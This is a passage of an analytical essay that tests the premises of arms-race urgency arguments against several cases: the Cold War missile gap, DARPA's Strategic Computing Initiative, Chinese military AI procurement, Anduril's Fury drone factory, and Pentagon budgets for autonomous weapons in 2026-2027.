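According to Bird and Bird, the government started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at the same time and created new financial aid for college students. The Air Force spread its bombers over more bases, kept some of the planes in the air, and prepared to put its new Minuteman ICBMs in hardened shelters.

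Some of the American response made sense even without a missile gap. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, argued in 1959 that missile totals mattered less than whether American forces could survive a surprise attack and strike back. On that view, it was useful to protect the bombers but not to match an imagined Soviet total. But RAND's calculations also relied on the inflated forecasts. Its analysts tested their conclusions against an attack with 150 or 250 missiles, which they considered a cautious assumption. From 1959 the Air Force was their main source of intelligence, so most of them did not know that other agencies expected far fewer Soviet missiles.

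Premise 1, that the rival is close or ahead, was true of the first tests but false of missiles ready to fire. Premise 2, that falling behind would do serious harm, was plausible on the evidence of the time, because American bombers were kept at a limited number of bases. Extra money produced missiles, as premise 3 requires, but it increased a lead that the United States already had. The evidence on premise 4, about the rival's response, is unclear. The Soviet force grew from 4 launchers to 91 in two years, but most of that growth came from missiles that were already in development.

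The controversy also led to the kind of failure that premise 5 concerns. Eisenhower had stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months, partly because he hoped for an arms control agreement. Political pressure to find the missiles helped persuade him to resume the flights. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot. That ended the flights, three months before CORONA first worked.

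### Japan's computers and DARPA's plan

In the early 1980s DARPA itself used the plans of a new rival, Japan, to win money from Congress, even though Japan was an American ally. Japan's trade ministry had launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason and that used many processors at once.

That September, Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, proposed a six-year American programme costing $648 million to $730 million. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that his reason for spending so much was competition with Japan, which had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade. Kahn called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field" and believed Japan planned to spend five times as much as the Americans on general AI technology.

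Kahn wanted to support promising research and let uses emerge from it. He compared this to the Lewis and Clark expedition across North America, whose leaders could not have said beforehand what they would find. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought that Congress would pay only for specific military systems with deadlines. Cooper prevailed, and DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), promised three demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

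The first five years of the plan were expected to cost about $600 million, including $50 million in fiscal 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. DARPA left the budgets for later years open. Its planners pictured the program as a pyramid, with chips and computer networks at the bottom, faster computers above them, then abilities such as vision and speech, and the military systems near the top. War on the Rocks notes that the plan depended on increasing computing power many times over by linking processors in parallel.

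The plan's military case differed from the argument about Japan. The plan called for computers that would help American forces hold out against "massed forces", meaning larger armies, and also promised "enormous new commercial markets". An officer worried about Soviet tanks and a member of Congress worried about Japanese chips could therefore support the same programme. But a Japanese lead in computing would not have shown that the Soviet army was about to field intelligent weapons.

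### The three demonstrations

The naval system was the clearest success. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes how the system's developers installed computers near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed them the same data the headquarters received. They kept this test bed separate so that a fault could not affect real operations. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. By 1987 the system could cut some planning tasks from fifteen hours to 90 minutes, and its first part was helping to monitor ships. A related system went to sea in 1986, although it could not yet work in real time.

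Pilot's Associate got as far as a simulator. Lockheed's version combined five expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. They covered mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the surrounding situation, tactics and communication with the pilot. In a March 1988 test, the software found a stuck fuel valve, revised the mission plan and advised the pilot how to evade an attack, but it needed 180 minutes of computing for a 30-minute flight.

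The five programs sometimes gave conflicting advice, and Lockheed's engineers had to devise a way of inferring what the pilot was trying to do. The software also could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres and predict where they would leave the aircraft. These problems were more serious than a lack of speed, because faster computers were on the way. By about 1991 it was clear that the system would not enter service, although engineers used some of the lessons in later projects.

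The autonomous land vehicle was the most ambitious of the three projects. DARPA wanted it to travel more than thirty miles across a battlefield, at a top speed of almost forty miles an hour, and report what it saw. The planners thought it would need a computer that could carry out 10 billion to 100 billion instructions a second, while comparable machines at the time managed 30 or 40 million. Clinton Kelly, who led the planning of all three, asked researchers what progress they expected in computer vision, decided they were too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent". The Army saw no urgent need for the vehicle and would not commit money to its early development.

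In tests from 1985, the vehicle followed a road by itself at low speed, but it was far from capable of serving as a battlefield scout. DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s. Good Science Project counts it among the programme's biggest disappointments, at least in the short term. The Navy, by contrast, had wanted its system from the start and had helped pay for it.

DARPA spent about $1 billion extra on computer research between 1983 and 1993 but never built the general machine intelligence it had promised. Roland and Shiman conclude that the parts of the programme did not connect as planned. Managers dropped the weaker parts and moved the stronger ones into a new programme for high performance computing. Its stated purpose was to solve large scientific and technical problems, so DARPA could keep funding fast computers without having to deliver machine intelligence.

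Japan's project had also faded by then. Its engineers built working parallel computers for programs based on formal logic, but few companies wanted them, and cheaper general-purpose machines were improving quickly. The main phase ended in 1992 without giving Japan the lead that Americans had feared, and the trade ministry offered the software free to anyone.

Japan was pursuing the technology, so part of premise 1 held, but its results fell short of its ambitions and it was not ahead in AI. Falling behind might have damaged American industry and left the Pentagon dependent on foreign chips. That harm would have been real, but slower than the one people feared in 1957. Premise 3 held only in part, because money helped with speech recognition and naval planning but could not make up for how immature computer vision was. Premise 4 was barely tested, because Japan's project failed for internal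 reasons. Since DARPA fielded no autonomous weapons from the programme, the main risk under premise 5 was wasted money.

### The dispute over machine judgement

Some computer scientists objected to the programme because its machines were intended for military use. Many of them belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that had grown out of concern about nuclear war. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) covers the group's history from 1981 to 1992. The group argued that machine judgement in weapons would be unreliable because programmers can prepare a computer only for situations they foresee, and war produces many that nobody foresees. Computers lacked the common sense that people can fall back on, and their software could not be fully tested because no exercise reproduces a real war. The group feared that talk of intelligent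 machines would lead officers to trust computers with decisions the machines could not make safely, above all decisions about nuclear weapons.

In the 1983 plan, DARPA's planners had already agreed with much of this diagnosis. They described a radar that was supposed to track aircraft automatically in a recent conflict. When enemy planes approached in groups of four and then split up in four directions, the radar kept pointing at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Programmers at home needed several days to correct the fault. The planners concluded that forces needed more adaptable computers. They expected expert systems to explain their reasoning and let users change the rules quickly, which would leave people free "to define objectives and to render judgments".

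Pentagon officials made a similar promise to Congress. Schwartz reported at the time that they said "men and computers will operate as collaborators" in controlling complex weapons, and that the side with the better technology would win. But DARPA's planners thought defence against nuclear missiles would allow so little time that "almost complete reliance" on automated systems was likely, and they acknowledged that the decisions would be highly complex and unpredictable. This was close to the situation that worried the critics most.

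Events in the 1980s supported the critics on reliability. The software was useful at Pearl Harbor, where it helped people draw up plans but left the decisions to them. It was not good enough for a cockpit, where a pilot has seconds to act. According to Good Science Project, Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, the Air Force officers in charge of Pilot's Associate, wrote in 1991 that engineers lacked techniques for verifying and validating such systems. Even a version that worked well would therefore have been hard to approve. This is weaker evidence about later software, which learns from data rather than following hand-written rules.

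### Useful research from a false alarm

Someone who accepts that both gaps were exaggerated can still defend the spending, because research funded out of mistaken fear may still be good. After Sputnik, ARPA funded work that led to the internet. DARPA also takes credit for automated speech recognition, small satellite-navigation receivers and early investment in the technology behind mRNA vaccines. The Strategic Computing Initiative contributed to some of this progress. By 1987 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a system that recognised 1,000 spoken words in real time with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

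These are substantial benefits, but they don't show that the alarm was necessary. DARPA chooses the examples, and it lists its achievements but not its failures. Others might have done some of the work anyway. When DARPA cut its speech recognition contracts in the mid-1970s, researchers at universities and companies carried on, and later systems built on their work.

The defence also applies much better to research than to weapons. Scientists can use a discovery for many purposes, whatever persuaded Congress to pay for it, but a missile that the Air Force bought to match a non-existent Soviet force has few other uses. CORONA, among the most valuable products of the missile gap, was meant to find out whether the fear was justified. Spending on intelligence can be useful whether or not a claimed gap is real, because either answer helps a government decide what to buy.

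A false or exaggerated threat can also distort the research. Kahn had wanted to support the most promising work in computing. To sell the programme to Congress, Cooper needed military systems its members could picture, and one result was a robot scout the Army had not asked for. But Congress might have given Kahn's version much less money, and the demand for results did produce the naval system.

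### The same argument today

DARPA's leaders still justify its work by pointing to rivals. In 2015 Prabhakar, then its director, warned Congress that American pre-eminence "cannot be taken for granted", because advanced components once almost exclusive to American forces were spreading through the world market. She also argued that the most complex weapons took decades to produce while technology was changing ever faster. Walker (2018), a later director, said in *A Review and Assessment of the Fiscal Year 2019 Budget Request* that DARPA was pursuing hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, with "a particular sense of urgency" because rivals were stepping up their research. He also cited China's heavy investment in semiconductors, but acknowledged that China was well behind.

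DARPA now describes itself as the nation's commitment "to never again face a strategic technical surprise". That aim is hard to argue against, because nobody sees a surprise coming. In 1960, people who believed the Soviet Union was hiding missiles kept believing it despite the lack of evidence, and an agency that guards against the unknown can always suggest that a rival is working on something in secret. Sputnik is a fair reason to have such an agency, but it does not show how much the agency should spend. DARPA's budget for 2026 is $4.322 billion, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027, about 17 per cent more.

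## Chinese military AI and the American response, 2025 to 2026

American officials now usually name China as the rival when they argue for moving quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called it "the main adversary" at a Senate hearing in May 2026, according to The Cipher Brief. The claimed gap is less simple than in 1960, because officials say the United States leads China in AI models but trails it in combat drones. Chinese planners also believe they have to catch up.

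### China's own case for urgency

Chinese military writers divide modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation gives the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatisation connects them through networks and data. Intelligentisation adds AI, which is meant to speed up decisions and make attacks more precise. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) traces a decisive change in doctrine to *Science of Military Strategy 2020*. That volume, from China's National Defense University, treats "intelligentised" warfare as the dominant form of future conflict.

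The Chinese justification rests on relative advantage, as the American one does. Kania (2021) found that the PLA sees AI as a unique opportunity to gain an operational advantage, and expects it to become as critical to victory as information technology. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 Chinese journals and newspapers. It reports that the PLA's most ambitious goal is to match or exceed American military capabilities by the middle of the century, which presumably means the PLA thinks it is still behind.

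The doctrine also suits a country that expects to fight a strong opponent. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describe system destruction warfare, in which the PLA would paralyse an enemy by striking its sensors, communications and command systems. AI would help to find the weak points.

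American plans have strengthened China's case for military AI. PLA planners paid close attention to the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon effort of the mid-2010s to stay ahead of rivals through new technology. In 2026 Xi Jinping told military leaders to integrate AI and autonomous systems more deeply into combat operations. *Artificial intelligence and drones by 2027*, a Censor.NET article that cites Bloomberg, links the order to Chinese concern about technological rivalry with Washington. The PLA is supposed to show significant progress by its centenary in 2027.

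China would also have reasons to buy decision software even if the United States slowed down. The PLA has not fought a major conflict since its war with Vietnam in 1979, and FPRI (2025), an American foreign policy institute, describes how the PLA uses wargames, predictive models and planning software as a substitute for combat experience. Probasco and colleagues add that the leadership doubts its officers' ability to make decisions. This matters for premise 4, about the rival's response, because some of what looks like a reaction to American weapons would probably happen anyway.

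### What the procurement requests contain

Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 requests for proposals, in which the PLA described what it wanted and invited companies to offer it. The PLA published these requests openly in 2023 and 2024, mainly to reach Chinese companies that had not worked for it before. The researchers used keywords and a language model to find the requests related to AI. The model also translated them, and the researchers then read a large subset themselves, referring back to the Chinese text.

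The study's definition of "AI-related" was broad and included data collection, virtual reality and smart manufacturing, so the total is not a count of AI weapons. The study focuses on software for sensing, communicating, targeting and making decisions. It largely leaves drones and robots to later papers, so it offers little evidence about who leads in combat drones.

The requests do show unusually specific ambitions. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict social unrest from news and social media, recognise submarines by sound, improve the homing of torpedoes or work out a satellite's orbit. Another described an "intelligent deepfake system" with a library of fabricated material in at least ten languages. The researchers see in the requests a particular interest in countering American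 strengths at sea and in space, and note that tracking ships and submarines would be vital in an invasion of Taiwan.

Later requests involve some of China's best commercial models. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a PLA unit that wanted a DeepSeek model for translating, writing documents, and analysing flight paths and images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of uncrewed vehicles. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of similar documents within six months of 2025, and Reuters' *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs* (2025) cites a dozen tenders that year.

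Many of the requests in the CSET study gave suppliers only three to six months to deliver. Budgets were mostly small, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons. They conclude that the PLA is running many cheap trials, probably without expecting each one to succeed, and argue that its pace should encourage the Pentagon to reform acquisition. The PLA's pace is a good argument for running more small trials but a weaker one for hurrying large weapons through testing, because a six-month trial of ship-recognition software is not comparable with the 12 years a major American weapon takes to reach its users.

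The requests also don't prove that the PLA has fielded anything. A request shows that a unit wanted a product and had some money for it, but not that a company delivered the product, that it worked against jamming and decoys, or that soldiers learned to use it. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot measure adoption or performance. An earlier CSET study examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020. Contracts are better evidence because a supplier has at least agreed to deliver, but they don't show that the equipment worked either.

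The public record could also understate Chinese progress, because it excludes classified projects. The CSET study is hard for outsiders to check, since the documents are no longer online and the researchers chose not to cite individual requests. This evidence establishes the first half of premise 1, that China is pursuing military AI across a wide range of uses, but leaves open whether China is close or ahead.

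China's progress may not be smooth. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by the three CSET researchers, draws on three years of procurement requests. According to The Decoder's summary of the essay, *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the PLA lacks much of the training data it needs, such as classified images of military equipment and the electronic signatures of radars. The researchers still expect rapid experiments to help China keep the gap with the United States narrow, even if individual systems fail.

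### From the parade to the Ohio factory

At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, Chinese forces displayed several models of drone designed to fly into battle alongside piloted fighters. The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*, published in April 2026, reports that Pentagon officials then concluded that the American combat drone programme lagged China's, citing three unnamed defence and intelligence officials. The government pressed American companies to move faster. In March 2026 Anduril, a defence technology company, began making a similar drone, the Fury, at a new factory near Columbus, Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. A defence official described the early start as part of an effort to close the gap.

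The parade may have led Anduril to bring Fury production forward from July to March, but it cannot explain the decision to build the factory, which Anduril announced about eight months before the parade. Plant Services' *Anduril Industries opens Fury autonomous aircraft manufacturing facility in Ohio* reports that the first Fury left the production line on 27 July 2026, 557 days after the announcement, which places the announcement in January 2025.

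Even the early start may have had other causes. Stone (2026), in *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days*, attributed growing American interest in uncrewed aircraft to their successes in Ukraine and Iran. The Fury was already part of an Air Force programme to pair such aircraft with piloted ones. Anduril had designed it to be easy to build, choosing aluminium over titanium and using a business-jet engine. According to WVXU's *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (2026), Anduril's co-founder Matt Grimm said when the first aircraft appeared that "threats to our country have only accelerated", but he pointed to recent conflicts. Ohio's governor talked about the state's place in aviation and its investment in the project.

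The exchange was partly a response to a parade, but China probably does have a real lead in manufacturing. The New York Times reports that China's industrial strength lets it produce autonomous weapons on a scale the Pentagon cannot match. That would matter greatly in a long war, in which both sides would lose many drones. But observers cannot tell from a parade how many drones a country has in service, how well their software works, or whether pilots have learned to fight beside them. American analysts misjudged the size of the Soviet bomber force in 1955 by estimating it from the aircraft at an air show. The newspaper says it is unclear which country is furthest ahead.

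The early start brought some benefit. Anduril finished the first Ohio-built Fury in the month when it had originally planned to begin manufacturing, and the line can produce up to 150 a year. By October the factory had more than 300 workers, according to J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026), more than Anduril had planned for the end of the year. Premise 3 therefore holds to the extent that faster work produced aircraft sooner. Whether the time gained improves America's relative position depends on how many drones China builds in the meantime and how soon American squadrons can use theirs.

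Starting early also carried a risk. Anduril began producing the Fury about three months before the Air Force selected it for production in June. If flight tests reveal a serious fault, Anduril may have to modify the aircraft it has already built, and it would have more to modify as output grows.

Intelligence officials told The New York Times that Chinese, American and Russian operatives watch one another's factory lines and displays, so China may in turn cite the Ohio plant as a reason to build more drones. The CSET researchers call this a "cycle of iterative technological change". The newspaper also reports that Probasco analysed procurement documents and found that China was trying to replicate the Joint Fires Network, an American system that links sensors and weapons around the world. The security dilemma would work this way in practice, although China has reasons besides American purchases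 to want its own systems. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, argues that the build-up may prevent a major war by deterring both sides. He could be right, but he has a financial interest in the build-up because his company sells the weapons.

### Three American claims about who is ahead

Michael told the Senate hearing that the United States had a "six to 12 month lead" in AI. IANS's *AI arms race drives Pentagon overhaul* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House hearing the same month that China was investing "upwards of $300 billion in energy and compute infrastructure". These statements and the reported lag in drones make up much of the public case for urgency.

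| Claim | Who made it | Evidence for it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States leads in AI models by 6 to 12 months | Michael, in May 2026 | A Commerce Department evaluation; CSET also places China behind | Whether the lead extends to military use |
| The United States lags in combat drones | Three unnamed officials, in April 2026 | The parade and China's manufacturing strength | How many Chinese drones are in service, and how well they work |
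| China is investing over $300 billion in energy and computing for AI | Stanley, in May 2026 | No source in the IANS report | The period covered and the military share |

The claim about models has the best support. Michael cited an evaluation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that the American lead had grown by a few months. The institute is part of the Commerce Department, so it is separate from the Pentagon but belongs to the same government. Probasco and colleagues, who are outside the government, agree that China trails in frontier models, but they do not estimate the lead in months, and they also describe China as competitive in large language models.

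The United States could easily lose a lead of this size before its armed forces benefit from it. If a Chinese company matches an American model nine months later, but the PLA takes a year less than the Pentagon to put the technology to use, Chinese forces will have the capability first. Probasco and colleagues warn that America's lead in models does not guarantee a lead in military use. Andrew Lohn's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published by CSET in September 2026, likewise argues that winning the AI race guarantees no military benefit unless a country knows how it will turn better AI into victory.

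The $300 billion figure is a much weaker measure of military strength. It covers energy and computing for "sovereign AI", most of which could serve civilian companies as well as the PLA. Michael told the senators that American laboratories would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI within the next couple of years, so the Chinese figure alone cannot show who is ahead. The New York Times reports that some researchers put Chinese spending on military AI at roughly the American level, but both governments keep part of their budgets secret.

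The claims do not contradict each other, because a country can lead in models and lag in factories. But officials treat both the lead and the lag as reasons to move faster. Michael wanted to extend the lead, and other officials wanted to close the gap in drones. If no comparison could weaken the belief in urgency, it resembles the belief in hidden Soviet missiles. Supporters can reply that a short lead needs defending, which is reasonable if they can say how much faster the United States must go and what the extra speed would achieve.

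In September 2026 Stanley rejected calls to slow AI development, saying that the American technology sector "is ahead" and that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders had called for an international agreement with China to pause. Stanley's objection is a serious one against the United States pausing alone, but it doesn't address a pause by both countries. Each side would need a way to check that the other had paused, which is difficult when much of the work is secret.

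A country can also gain a relative advantage by slowing its rival. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed chips between 2023 and 2026, including one from a PLA laboratory for 16 Nvidia H100 processors, whose export to China the United States restricts. They conclude that wider access to such chips would probably strengthen the PLA. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA cannot rely on American chips and does not need them. The requests show that some PLA units want the chips, but not how many they obtain.

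American policy on chips has been less consistent than the government's warnings might suggest. In December 2025 the government moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China. Senator Elissa Slotkin told Michael that she could not understand the decision, given the importance of winning. He answered that selling older chips might keep China dependent on American technology and discourage it from developing its own. Selling chips and restricting them are both meant to give the United States an advantage over China, and the choice between them depends on how quickly China could replace American chips.

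Michael also accused China of "distilling" American models, which means training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities cheaply. The Chinese government rejects the accusation. If it is true, China soon gains part of every American advance, which weakens premise 4. Protecting American models better might then do more for the American lead than developing them faster.

### Human control and Chinese warnings about haste

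Meng Xiangqing, who led China's delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore, said in 2026 that humans must keep the final decision over weapon systems. Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons* reports his warning that letting algorithms decide matters of life and death could make scenes from *The Terminator* real. He said that China opposed lethal intelligent weapons "that lack human control" and would support a binding treaty "when conditions are mature".

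Both phrases leave China considerable freedom. A commander could approve a drone swarm's attack and let the drones choose individual targets, and officials could still call this human control. Nobody has said which conditions must mature before a treaty, so China can keep developing such weapons in the meantime. Two American officials told The New York Times that China was developing systems for dozens of drones to coordinate attacks without human input. If so, the policy either permits such systems or has not restrained their developers. But the officials have an interest in stressing the threat, and the requests in the CSET study do not establish whether their claim is true.

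The two governments have reached one narrow agreement. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). The agreement is not binding and does not cover conventional drones.

Chinese concern about haste predates the present contest. *China is worried an AI arms race could lead to accidental war*, a Verge article from 2019, reported that experts and politicians in China feared that rushing AI into weapons could start a war by accident. In April 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that the military use of AI was accelerating and its dangers were becoming clearer by the day, according to a Japanese-language report by People's Daily Online (2026). Such statements may not reflect what the PLA is doing, since diplomats have reason to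 make them to foreign audiences in any case.

Chinese military writing is better evidence, because its writers are mainly addressing one another. Wang and colleagues found that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognise major obstacles to integrating AI, and that integration could create weaknesses for an enemy to exploit. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) had already examined Chinese views of the technical problems. RT en Español's *China acelerará la integración de la IA en sus Fuerzas Armadas* (2026) quotes a defence ministry spokesman as saying in August 2026 that China would build an intelligent military system "gradually", although the headline is about acceleration.

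The PLA's weaknesses may make adopting AI quickly especially dangerous. The CSET researchers fear that the PLA will use AI to replace the judgement of inexperienced officers, who would be least able to notice a bad recommendation. An enemy could also mislead systems that draw on public information by flooding social media with false signals. The software might then mistake an exercise for preparation for an attack, and officers who distrusted their own judgement might act on its assessment.

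Shanahan, a retired general who helped start the Pentagon's work on military AI, told The New York Times that countries could field untested and unsafe systems because "we each feel like the other side is hiding something from us". The newspaper also describes a RAND exercise in which a system run by the United States and Japan responded to a North Korean missile launch with an unexpected counterattack. The exercise shows how a fast system could defeat a government's purpose in buying it, but not how likely that is.

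International rules will not arrive soon. In November 2026 the parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although 163 states had called for negotiations the month before. If the talks take the full two years, they will end in late 2028, after the PLA's 2027 deadline and more than two years after the first Fury left the Ohio factory.

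## Replicator and the budget for autonomous weapons, 2023 to 2026

China's strength in manufacturing worried the Pentagon well before the Beijing parade. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The systems would be "attritable", or cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. Hicks argued that China's biggest advantage was having more ships, missiles and people, and that cheap drones would help offset it.

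The claim about China's numbers was sound, since China has a larger navy and army than the United States. The plan was more doubtful on premise 4, the rival's response. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts Chinese drones at more than 80 per cent of the global market. China could therefore respond to cheap American drones with a larger number of its own.

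### Hundreds instead of thousands

By the deadline of August 2025, Replicator had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which circle over a battlefield until they have a target and then dive into it. A Switchblade costs roughly $100,000, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. The programme had therefore missed its goals for both quantity and price.

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed two officials who had worked on Replicator, and both blamed bureaucracy. Hicks had chosen to use money the armed services already had, because she thought a separate budget would mean "new bureaucracy" and delay. But the services insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee drawn from the services chose the aircraft, and some of its officers may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. One office then managed the Switchblade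 aircraft and another managed its munition. This account is specific enough to be credible, though officials have an obvious reason to blame procedure for a disappointing result. American industry was also too weak to produce large numbers quickly, and no contract could have changed that in two years.

The Switchblade also performed poorly under the heavy electronic jamming in Ukraine, which its early tests had not prepared it for. The United States began sending Switchblades to Ukraine in 2022, so the inadequate testing probably came before Replicator and did not result from its deadline. The deadline may still have mattered, because buyers with only two years have to choose mainly among drones that companies can already make.

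In Replicator's defence, it fielded the Switchblades quickly by Pentagon standards, as Steckler accepts. Hicks also wanted to establish a fast way of buying that officials could reuse, which a count of drones does not measure. But the Pentagon has since abandoned a main feature of her method, the reliance on existing budgets.

### From $226 million to $54.6 billion

Replicator's successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, develops, tests and fields large numbers of drones and other uncrewed systems, and has a budget line of its own. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the table of research programmes in the 2027 budget request, gives these figures for the group:

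| Source of money | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriations | None | $1.0 billion |
| Reconciliation | $225.9 million | $53.6 billion |
| Total | $225.9 million | $54.6 billion |

The request for the group is about 242 times its 2026 budget, and 98 per cent of the requested money depends on reconciliation. Even without that money, the group's budget would more than quadruple. The request is also more than twice the $25.7 billion that the Pentagon wants for all its science and technology (codes 6.1 to 6.3).

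The Pentagon lists the whole sum under code 6.4, which covers advanced components and prototypes. Much of it would pay for other things. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) divides the $53.6 billion into five parts:

| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defending against enemy drones | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying forces while under attack | $13.5 billion |
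| Software and systems that let machines work together | $4.5 billion |
| Staff and internal systems | $4.3 billion |

Less than a third of the money would buy uncrewed systems, and only about 8 per cent would go specifically to making them work together. More than a quarter would go to defences against drones. These should worry China less than attack drones would, although they could also protect an advancing army.

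Hegseth told an Army conference in October 2026 that the Pentagon would be dealing with "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack systems that year and millions later. In December 2025 the Army had announced a $1 billion programme to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. At that price, $16.9 billion would buy more than five million, though the money must also cover larger and more expensive machines. The Army expected to receive only tens of thousands of drones in 2026, but Hegseth may have meant the fiscal year that had just begun, or drones for all the services.

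At the same conference, Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous systems. C4ISRNET treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion request, but the budget table shows that almost all of that request was already reconciliation money, so adding the two would probably count the same money twice.

Senator Joni Ernst brought up the size of the increase at the Senate hearing in May. According to The Cipher Brief, she also asked whether Directive 3000.09 could keep up with it, and Emil Michael agreed that the policy needed updating.

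### The request in Congress

The administration wanted about $1.5 trillion for defence in fiscal 2027, including $350 billion from reconciliation. The Pentagon argued that reconciliation would give it more flexibility to make large, one-time investments, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

Senior Republicans objected early. Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate subcommittee on defence appropriations, said in June that another reconciliation bill with defence money was "not an option", according to *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026). The House Appropriations Committee called the plan "risky and uncoordinated". Its spending bill gave the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group $1 billion, the amount in the ordinary request, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*.

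The House took the first step towards reconciliation by adopting a budget resolution, but the resolution passed by only two votes and allowed $60 billion for all of defence. Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*, reports that the Senate did not vote on a resolution before the midterm elections in November. Democrats won both chambers in those elections and take control in January 2027.

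Senate Republicans proposed a different solution in November, an appropriation bill that would move nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the ordinary budget and add $3 billion for the group. If that $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion already requested, the group would receive about 18 times its 2026 budget but only 7 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* defends this approach. Companies build factories when they expect orders to continue, so a single large payment may produce less capacity than smaller annual sums. The committee also found that the Pentagon was spending reconciliation money more slowly than ordinary appropriations. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, officials had committed only half the defence money in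 it. The committee has an interest in this dispute, because reconciliation gives other committees control over money it would normally allocate. But slow spending is a serious problem for premise 3, which requires extra money to change the relative position.

President Trump continued to press for the full amount. On 2 December he wrote that the request "cannot be cut" and would leave other countries unable to compete, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump seeks $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027*. He also claimed that China's military spending exceeded $4 trillion once subsidies were included. He gave no source for that figure, which would be about a fifth of China's economy.

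By then, few people in Congress expected the reconciliation bill to pass. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, had said that it "is not going to happen", but he saw better prospects for a version with around $100 billion, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that the large bill would probably not pass. He still hoped to reach $1.5 trillion through "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*.

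The two annual bills were also unfinished in early December. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that Congress had not agreed on total spending and faced a government shutdown if it did not act by 11 December. The House Armed Services Committee had approved its authorisation bill on 4 June, but the two chambers still had to agree on a final text. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warns of a growing risk that the Pentagon will have to operate under a stopgap law for the whole year, which would normally rule out new programmes.

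Michael said in June that if reconciliation failed, the Pentagon would consider giving up some "exquisite" (complex and expensive) weapons to keep buying cheap drones. The administration could have made that choice at the start by putting the drones in the ordinary budget and leaving less urgent items to reconciliation. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding*, Hegseth answered that the Pentagon would "love" to use the regular process but would use reconciliation if it could not. The article also reports that officials accepted that some priorities might have to wait until fiscal 2028.

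### Autonomous Warfare Command

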